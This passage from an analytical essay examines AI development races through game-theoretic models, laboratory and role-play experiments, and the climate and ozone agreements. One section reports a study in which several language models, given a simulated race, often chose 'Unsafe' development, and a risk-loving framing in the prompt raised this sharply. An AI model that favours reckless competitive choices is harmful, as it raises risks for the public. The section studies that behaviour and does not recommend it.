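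Until then, profits depend on both firms' capabilities. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at g times that rate. Joint pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps taking its customers.

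Fudenberg and Koh separate the model's three regions by comparing these two costs with the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not |
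| Between the two costs | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The effective hazard is then 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region, between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1. By the paper's formulas, a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold gets 0.4 times its current profit rate if both pace and about 0.345 times if both race, so both firms prefer to pace. But if a firm has a small lead and expects its rival to race whatever happens, it gets 0.3448 from racing on and only 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up. The firms will therefore race if each expects the other to.

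The condition for pacing to last is that each firm values permanent joint pacing at least as much as permanent joint racing at every level of capability they will reach. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a broad class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The firms sustain pacing by agreeing, in effect, that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. Because each sees the other's progress at once, a firm that speeds up gains nothing before the other responds. Their main model therefore has no counterpart to the dilemma at a loss of 150, where each state gained by racing while the other stopped. Barrett's complaint about threats that nobody would carry out seems to apply, since after a lapse both firms would prefer to resume pacing. But the paper also gives a more forgiving strategy that works under the same condition. If one firm gets ahead, the other races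 to catch up, the leader decides when to wait for it, and they pace together once they are level.

The forgiving strategy leads to pacing only from some starting points. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting would mean a long pause with the danger still present, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Starting late can therefore rule out pacing for firms that would have chosen it earlier.

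Faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes a race slightly less risky, which encourages racing, but it also reduces the growth that pacing firms give up, and this second effect is larger. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does greater patience, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race. But where the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, firms may still race even if safety progress is close to its maximum speed. Funding safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain but cannot guarantee that firms choose it.

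Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm releases it, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival believes that both are pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the cheating firm has a lead equal to the delay times (1 − g), which the rival can no longer erase by racing too. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, cheating is worth about 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and nearly 0.417 if it takes very long to notice. Pacing is worth 0.4, so it holds only if the delay is no longer than about 0.6 units of time in their game.

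The delay matters only for intermediate hazards. Firms would not pace below the lower boundary even without a delay, and they can pace above the upper one however long the delay is. Between the two, firms themselves could benefit from being monitored. The paper suggests placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside each company to report on models before release. One government could require this of all developers in its territory. According to the paper, its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where the same remedy would mean letting a foreign inspector, or someone both sides trust, into the laboratories.

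The model assumes that a disaster would wipe out all of a firm's future profits, which favors self-restraint. But it leaves out everyone else's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about those would find pacing easier. The lower boundary is too high for the public, because a hazard too small to make a profitable firm slow down may still be far more than a government would accept for its citizens. Laws would therefore still be needed even if the firms trusted each other perfectly. The firms' interests can also conflict with safety because, for some values of the discount rate and the hazard, both do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing steadily.

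### Why more teams, or more information, could raise the danger

An older model gives the opposite result on information. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. Knowing more about the other teams increases the danger. Extra teams and extra hostility between them can also increase it, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in deciding the winner.

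Adding competitors can make each one more willing to take risks, because each has less to lose. In another invented example, several equally skilled teams compete for one prize. If all are careful, each has an equal chance of winning. A team that alone abandons safety is certain to finish first, but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which it gets nothing, so it can expect 40% of the prize on average. That is less than the half it would expect by being careful against one rival, but more than the third it would expect against two.

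This is a second way the number of firms matters, and it partly supports the hope that a few developers are easier to restrain than many. But a few developers may still not restrain themselves. If the chance of disaster were 40% instead of 60%, cheating would be worth 60% of the prize, and even two teams would be tempted.

Whether information about a rival helps depends on what a team can do with it. Fudenberg and Koh describe the earlier model as a static game, in which developers decide only once. A team that learns, just before that decision, that a rival is level with it also learns that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The rival has no later chance to respond, so the news can only increase the temptation to make that cut. In the 2026 model, a team can always respond later, and information about its rival makes it possible to respond to cheating.

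The models also differ in whether the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it never does. A lead brings a firm higher profits for as long as it lasts, and the other firm can make the lead less valuable by speeding up. In the older model, the first team to succeed gets the prize. The newer model better fits developers who expect AI to keep improving for decades, while the older one is much closer to the situation of those who believe that the first system able to automate AI research will give its owner an unbeatable lead. As these developers approach that point, the threat of future retaliation deters them less. A reporting rule would therefore do the most good if it started early and ran continuously, and could do harm if it consisted of one announcement near the end of a race.

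### What two-player models omit

With only two developers, an agreement between them covers everyone. A third developer that has not agreed can catch up while the other two slow down. If the leaders move at half speed and the outsider is one year of full-speed work behind, it can draw level in two years by working at full speed. The leaders then have to choose between racing again and letting a firm with no commitment to safety take the lead. If all three are in one country, its government can bind the outsider by law, but the leaders' governments cannot bind a firm abroad.

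Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a larger population of 100 developers, who tended to copy whoever was doing better. Developers that ignored safety worked faster but risked a disaster that would wipe out their gains. When the final prize was close and ignoring safety made work one and a half times as fast, regulation was useful only if the probability of disaster was between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers became careful without any rule. Below it, developers as a group did better by taking the risk. The results held when more than two developers raced at once. However, the model counts only the developers' average benefit. No government would accept a 30% chance of disaster merely because developers come out ahead on average, so the lower limit is a poor guide to when the public needs a rule.

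Competitors also differ in size and influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. Reckless development became less common in nearly all conditions, and they suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority, which fits the hope of regulating AI through its leading firms. But their simulations had between 100 and 1,024 players, and it is doubtful that the result carries over to a frontier with about five developers.

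In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also know exactly where the safety threshold lies and how quickly danger rises above it. Nobody can measure either for real AI systems, and two governments that study the same evidence may reach different conclusions. In the earlier example with two states, suppose one believes it would lose 300 in a disaster while the other puts its own loss at 150. The worried state stops. The other then races because the risk is now lower, and it expects a payoff of 1, while the worried state expects −18. A treaty that only required both to stop would offer the confident state nothing. But if the worried state paid it 2 to stop and could check that it had, both would be better off by their own estimates. Experiments can test whether people find such bargains when they actually play these games.

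## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

### Climate games played for money

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put groups of six people in roughly the position of six countries facing dangerous climate change, with real money at stake. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper that reuses the design, describes the rules. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, or €20 per player, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the session.

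Most groups missed the target. Even when the probability of loss was 90%, only about half of them reached it.

The failures at lower risk are unsurprising. With a 10% chance of loss, players who pay nothing and let the group fail can expect to keep €36 each, while those who pay their fair share and succeed keep €20. With a 50% chance, both plans are worth €20. Only at 90% is failure clearly worse, at €4 against €20. At that risk, nobody in a group that is exactly on course gains by cheating either, because holding back €2 would put the remaining €20 at a 90% risk. These players therefore shared an interest in reaching the target, yet half the groups still failed, apparently because they could not agree on who would pay. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, higher risk did raise contributions, but most groups fell just short of the target,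 so their contributions did not protect them.

Later versions changed one condition at a time. In *Resource heterogeneity*, players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60, and the poorer ones gave more relative to their means, which is the injustice its title refers to. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. The improvement came from cooperative players, who were less likely to give up when the fund fell behind, while committed free-riders ignored the messages.

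The variation that matters most for AI is whether players know the target. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe with groups that knew only a range. Cooperation was strong when groups knew the exact amount and collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little to reduce cooperation.

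The euro game shows why. Suppose every player has €20 left and the fund is €2 short of a known target. The last €2 removes a 90% risk of losing €20, so it is worth €18 to whoever pays it. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be any amount between €60 and €180. Another €2 lowers the probability of falling short by less than two percentage points, which is worth about 30 cents to the person paying. Each player would rather keep the €2, although missing the target is no less dangerous.

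Frontier AI looks much more like the second case, since nobody can measure its safety threshold. A government that slows its firms by a month cannot show that the month made the difference. Evidence that narrowed the range of possible thresholds could therefore help an agreement even if it did not change the expected damage.

The share of groups that succeed in these games is very weak evidence of how states would behave, because the students risk €40 while states risk losing coastline. Diplomats also have years to negotiate, staff to help them and other issues on which they can trade concessions. The difference in results between two versions of the same game is better evidence, because the students and the stakes were similar in both. Even so, governments may not respond to uncertainty as strongly as students do.

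### Playing on behalf of others

Heads of government negotiate on behalf of voters who can replace them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* added elected representatives to the climate game, with 630 students from five German universities in 45 sessions. In some sessions, students played for themselves in groups of six or 18. In the others, 18 students formed six "countries" of three, and each country elected one member to play for it. Every group played three games, so voters could dismiss a representative whose results they disliked. If a group failed, the probability of loss was 90%.

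Voters tended to choose selfish representatives. These representatives used extortion, which here means paying less than a fair share while leaving the others better off covering the gap than letting the group fail. If the fund is €4 short in the last round and another player has €20 left, that player can expect to keep €2 by refusing and €16 by paying. If the player pays, the group meets its target and the extortioner keeps the money they withheld.

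Like Putnam's negotiator with a narrow win-set, the extortioner gets a better deal. The result is also fairly encouraging, because the tough representatives made the others cooperate. But extortion works only if the other side knows exactly what it would lose if cooperation failed and has enough left to contribute. If the United States and China both try it, or if they disagree about the danger, neither has to give way. The experiment also doesn't cleanly separate states from firms, because a chief executive answers to a board and investors, who may prefer a hard bargainer too.

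A country can also divide the work of mitigation internally. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* had nine volunteers represent one country, either as a single group or as three subgroups of three, and took the results as support for the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's view that smaller units can handle part of a global problem. This offers some encouragement to an American state that legislates before Congress does, but it doesn't address what another country would do.

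### An AI race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 finished. In the experiment, each participant ran a company in a technological race against one other participant.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and it ended at random so that nobody could plan for the last round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

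Choosing Unsafe increased a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum, and one who chose it half the time faced half of it.

The table shows what each player could expect from making the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

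| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no collective-action problem. At 60% and 90%, both players do far better if both are careful, and a player choosing between these two fixed plans does best by matching the other. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

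The prize rule may explain part of this. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and takes all 100 points. Even at the highest setting, that choice carries only a 10% risk, and the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. With its single prize, the game is closer to the older race models than to Fudenberg and Koh's.

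Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a general taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence that risk matters, because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

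The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the other player had just made one, although a second analysis, which allowed for differences in general recklessness between pairs, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. The claim about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless.

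If people do copy a reckless rival, a rule that stops the first Unsafe move could prevent several others. The experiment supports this only loosely. The whole prize was worth £2, and every participant had a rival, so we can't tell how careful they would have been without one. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the case for regulating AI developers rests largely on harm to others.

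### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, then extended it to as many as five companies. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

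In the larger races, the companies split 4 points per round in proportion to their speed, and each company that chose Safe then lost 1 point. The next table shows the points each company earned per round when all of them made the same choice, and how often two OpenAI models chose Unsafe.

| Companies | Points if all are Safe | Points if all are Unsafe | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe |
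|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The more companies there are, the less they can afford to be careful. Five careful companies lose money in every round. If they tie at the end, they get 20 points each, whereas a company that finishes slightly ahead gets all 100. These incentives are similar to those in older race models, where extra competitors could increase the danger.

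The models responded inconsistently to the number of companies. GPT-5-nano was most reckless with four companies, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly changed. Pham and colleagues do not claim to have measured an effect of group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each setting had only ten races. Wording mattered far more than the number of rivals. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

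Such models also probably don't always understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. Results like these provide some evidence of how AI agents might behave if companies let them make competitive decisions, but they can't replace observing five human executives.

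### Firms and governments at the same table

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Unlike the laboratory games, it gives firms and governments separate players. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stood for two years. The teams negotiated, took up to two policy actions and assigned their researchers to projects, and they could keep some of this secret. A facilitator then decided what happened next, often by rolling dice.

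In most games, companies raced each other with their governments' support, through funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, governments raced each other directly, often after taking over their companies. A race between companies alone could develop when governments left them free and ignored the risks. American and Chinese companies usually ended up siding with their own governments, though the American companies deceived theirs much more often.

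Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it near the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release the most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed over an immediate safety concern. The government teams could have forced a delay, but their rules generally came late and dealt with the previous problem.

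In the simulation games, good outcomes almost always followed coordination between rivals, and effective coordination between states was especially important. A pause before the most advanced systems arrived also helped because it gave players time to check that those systems were safe. Good outcomes were most likely when players saw the danger early, built trust over years and signed agreements with strong verification. Few games reached an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and in those that did, somebody often cheated.

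Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that nationalisation solved the coordination problem most effectively, especially together with an international agreement. Nationalisation deals with both domestic relationships, because the rival firms now have one owner and the state no longer has to persuade them. The contest between two governments remained in these games, and it could still end in cyberattacks or war. A losing team sometimes attacked to stop the leader from finishing. This supports the bleak view that the interstate problem decides the outcome, although governments in the games seldom tried strong domestic rules early enough to show their potential effect.

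The result partly reflects the game's design. The designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first, and they made technical progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. They also facilitated the games and ruled on players' moves, and the findings come from their recollections. They had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games, so the account gives few counts and uses phrases such as "most games" and "a large minority".

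The players were not typical either. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk. Their refusal to wait is striking because such people might be expected to be more cautious than real executives. But they were trying to win a game with no lives at stake, which may have made them more willing to take risks. The games with a fixed location took place in Europe, the United States and Singapore, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce risk reflects how mostly Western players imagined China.

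Some evidence still supports taking role-play seriously. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. A race to transformative AI has not yet produced real decisions to compare with the game's predictions, so the game is more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often it would.

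### Whether voters insist on reciprocity

Surveys suggest that voters' willingness to make sacrifices for the climate depends less on other countries' actions than a government that wants to regulate alone may fear. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on cuts by other countries. People were more willing to punish polluting countries by other means, such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if those countries had broken a treaty. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer similarly found in *How robust is public support for unilateral climate policy?* (2015) that support for acting alone depended rather little on what other countries were doing.

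If opinion on AI works like opinion on climate, an American government could regulate its AI developers without waiting for China and lose few votes. But there is good reason to doubt the comparison. A country that burns less coal than its rival pays more for energy, but it doesn't expect the rival to use the extra coal to overpower it. Opponents of AI regulation warn that a Chinese lead in AI would bring military as well as commercial power. A voter could consistently support acting alone on emissions but not on AI, so only a survey question that mentions the possible Chinese lead would test how firm support for acting alone on AI is.

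Survey respondents also don't have to act on their answers. Someone who approves of a rule in principle may do nothing when a legislature weakens it, so broad support may not outweigh lobbying by the few developers who would bear the cost.

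## What the climate and ozone agreements show

Governments have made treaties to protect both the ozone layer and the climate, and they have done far better with the ozone layer. In both cases, much of the progress came from national laws. Comparing the two therefore helps to distinguish what a government can achieve by regulating its own firms from what it needs other governments for.

### How the European Union's cap reaches a firm

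The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, turns a promise made to other countries into a duty on individual plants. The EU caps the total that the power stations, factories and airlines in the system may emit each year, and lowers the cap over time. It issues one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne under the cap, selling some and giving others away. Every firm measures its emissions, has an independent verifier check them, and hands over one allowance per tonne. A firm that falls short pays a fine of at least €100 for each missing tonne and still owes the allowance.

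Firms may also trade allowances, which lowers the cost of staying under the cap. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes and hold 80 allowances. The first can cut its emissions for €30 a tonne and the second for €90. If each cuts 20 tonnes, the cuts cost €2,400 in total. If allowances sell for €60, the first plant can profit by cutting 40 tonnes and selling its 20 spare allowances to the second, which then doesn't need to cut anything. Total emissions are still 160 tonnes, but the cuts now cost €1,200.

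Emissions in the sectors covered by the EU's carbon market have halved since 2005, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), and fell by another 1.3% in 2025. The target for 2030 is a 62% cut. But the trading system did not cause all of the reduction. Governments also subsidised renewable power, which supplied 47.3% of the EU's electricity in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. Some factories also produced less. Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, attributes most of a 5.5% fall in German industrial emissions in 2025 to the weak economy.

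Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, used a statistical model to estimate what emissions would have been without the system. They found that it saved more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of all EU emissions. If the whole saving came from the half of EU emissions that the system then covered, it lowered those by nearly 8%. That is a real achievement, though much smaller than a halving. Allowances were cheap in those years, so the effect may have grown since. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, the EU issued more allowances than firms needed. *Carbon pricing and aggregate macroeconomic performance in the Eurozone* gives the cap as 2,298 million tonnes a year, more than the plants emitted.

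The system is also unusual as domestic regulation because it covers 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A Polish government that dislikes the cap cannot opt out while staying in the EU, and the European Commission can take a member state to a court whose rulings bind it. European states have therefore solved an interstate problem among themselves by giving some of their power to a common authority, but there is no such authority for the whole world.

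### What countries have promised, and what they do

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the goals of the Paris Agreement every year. Its October 2026 report, covered in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue and 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts afterwards. If they also met their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. UNEP no longer sees a way to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C to a small margin. To have an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would need to cut emissions from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and by 45% by 2035. The pledges would cut them by 5% to 8% by 2030 and by 11% to 15% by 2035.

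Projected warming is only 0.2°C higher under current policies than under governments' pledges, but even the pledges would leave warming more than a degree above 1.5°C. Governments' larger failure is therefore that they promise too little, since most of the excess warming would remain even if every government made its firms and households deliver what it had promised abroad.

The United States, the second-largest emitter, has left the Paris Agreement and no longer has a pledge under it, and President Trump has ordered the country out of the parent convention as well. UNEP therefore replaced the American pledge in its calculations with current American policies. This makes the gap between policies and pledges look narrower, although there has been little overall progress in closing it. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put warming under full pledges at 2.3°C to 2.5°C.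 The outlook worsened partly because of the American withdrawal and partly because UNEP revised its figures for past emissions upwards, according to a co-author, Anne Olhoff, in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions rose by the equivalent of 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered.

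### A charge at the border

A steelmaker in Germany that pays for its carbon emissions competes with steelmakers abroad that do not. To limit leakage, the EU first gave exposed industries most of their allowances free. It then introduced the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge took effect in January 2026, after two years in which importers had to report but not pay.

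An importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide the foreign plant released making the goods, at a price linked to that of EU allowances. If making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and allowances cost €75 each, the full charge is €150. If the foreign steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €20 a tonne at home, the importer deducts €40. At first, importers pay on only a small share of these emissions, because European producers still receive free allowances. The EU will phase out the free allowances by 2034 and raise the charge as it does so.

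The carbon charge on imports gives the EU some influence over producers it cannot regulate. It also gives those producers' governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU collects the money. The charge does not affect steel that a Chinese mill sells in China, or help a European firm that exports to a country without a carbon price.

Leakage has been smaller than industry warned. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled results from economic models in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* and found an average leakage rate of 14%, meaning that every 100 tonnes cut at home add 14 tonnes abroad. In these simulations, a border charge reduced the rate to 6%. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined actual trade flows in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* and found no evidence of leakage. Free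 allowances and low prices may explain that, so the finding is weak evidence of what would have happened under a strict cap with no protection. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, did find that under the Kyoto Protocol, countries with binding targets imported about 8% more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them.

A government can therefore overestimate how much it will lose by acting first. But moving a steel mill costs billions and takes years, while an AI developer can rent chips in another country within weeks, so a low relocation rate for steel is only weak evidence that AI developers would stay.

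### Whether free-riding is what holds countries back

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that the real conflict over climate policy is inside each country, between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain, such as makers of wind turbines or people whose homes are likely to flood. Most of the debate over climate agreements assumes instead that governments promise too little because each hopes to benefit from the others' cuts. Using quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, Aklin and Mildenberger found the evidence for such free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence.

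Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would cut emissions when others cut, stop when others stopped, and do little until a treaty kept free-riders in check. They found neither pattern. Finland, Norway and Sweden were taxing carbon by 1991, before the UN climate convention existed. When the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the EU went ahead with its own targets and built its emissions trading system. They argue that countries change course when a new coalition wins in domestic politics.

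If they are right, relations between states account for much less of the climate problem than diplomats believe, and a strong enough domestic coalition could solve most of it. The same argument would apply to AI. If an American government cited China as its reason for not regulating AI developers, the real reason might be that the developers, their investors and the US states that want data centres had won the argument at home.

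In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that standard models of free-riding predict neither of the two patterns. The absence of these patterns is therefore no evidence for or against the models.

A small example shows why. Suppose each of ten states can cut its emissions. The first tonne costs it $1, the second $2 and so on, and each tonne cut anywhere is worth $3 to every state. Acting alone, a state cuts three tonnes, because the fourth would cost it $4 and bring it only $3. It does this without a treaty and regardless of how much the other nine cut, which are the two things Aklin and Mildenberger observed. Yet each tonne is worth $30 to the ten states together, so they would all be better off if each cut 30. Free-riding here is the 27 tonnes that each state leaves uncut, and checking whether a state acts, or whether it copies its neighbours,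 doesn't reveal them. In some other models, a country even cuts less when others cut more, because the remaining damage is smaller.

Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but their reply offers no evidence that free-riding explains the actual shortfall. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) still maintain that such evidence is lacking.

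The two explanations are also more compatible than the exchange suggests. Domestic conflict can explain why a country does less than is good for itself, while free-riding can explain why it does less than is good for everyone. In the example, a coal lobby might hold its government to cutting one tonne when the national interest calls for three. Defeating the lobby would gain two tonnes, but the other 27 would still require an agreement because they benefit other countries. No one has measured how large each effect is for any real country.

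*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, calculates that other countries' pledged cuts add up to between 2.5 and 10.8 times the American ones. It suggests that American policy can lead to cuts elsewhere that benefit the United States. But the ratio only compares two totals, so it cannot show that other countries pledged because the United States did. Experiments on public opinion come closer to testing cause and effect. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested different kinds of pledge on people in ten major emitting countries, and only unconditional pledges raised support abroad for climate ambition. A government that pledges to act only if others do may therefore win over fewer foreign voters than one that pledges unconditionally.

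### What the United States did about CFCs by itself

Ozone is a closer match to frontier AI, because a few chemical companies, most of them in the United States, western Europe and Japan, made nearly all of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

Those chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer, whichever country the CFCs came from.

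American regulators banned CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans in 1978, before there was any treaty. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans. Manufacturers already had cheap alternatives, such as pumps and hydrocarbon gases, so the ban cost consumers little. World production fell for some years. But the American ban did not apply to factories abroad or to CFCs used in refrigerators, foam and solvents. As those uses grew, production of the two main CFCs climbed back close to its 1974 peak by 1987.

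*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) describes an official estimate that the United States would have benefited from making the cuts in the 1987 ozone treaty even if it had acted alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans $21 billion. Acting alone would bring them benefits of about $1.4 trillion over more than a century, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, and the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. These figures depend on long forecasts and on the value the agency put on a life, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that even large errors would not reverse the result.

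This makes the United States like the state in the earlier two-state example that stops even if its rival races. It could get nearly two fifths of the benefit by acting alone, but it needed other countries for the rest. Few governments think they are in that position on carbon.

DuPont opposed new rules for most of this period. It had said in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but it disputed the evidence, and around 1981, when stricter American rules looked unlikely, it cut back its research on substitutes. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit. The science had become more worrying after British researchers reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. A lawsuit by an environmental group was also pushing the American government towards new rules. Those rules would have bound DuPont but not European competitors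 such as Britain's ICI, whereas a treaty would bind them all. The substitutes were also more expensive than CFCs, so DuPont could expect to sell them in quantity only if governments took CFCs off the market.

Even then DuPont did not want a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over populated regions as well, the company announced that it would end CFC production.

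### Why the Montreal Protocol needed sanctions and money

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could have attracted the CFC factories that members were closing and exported CFCs to everyone else. To prevent this, the protocol banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them. It also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

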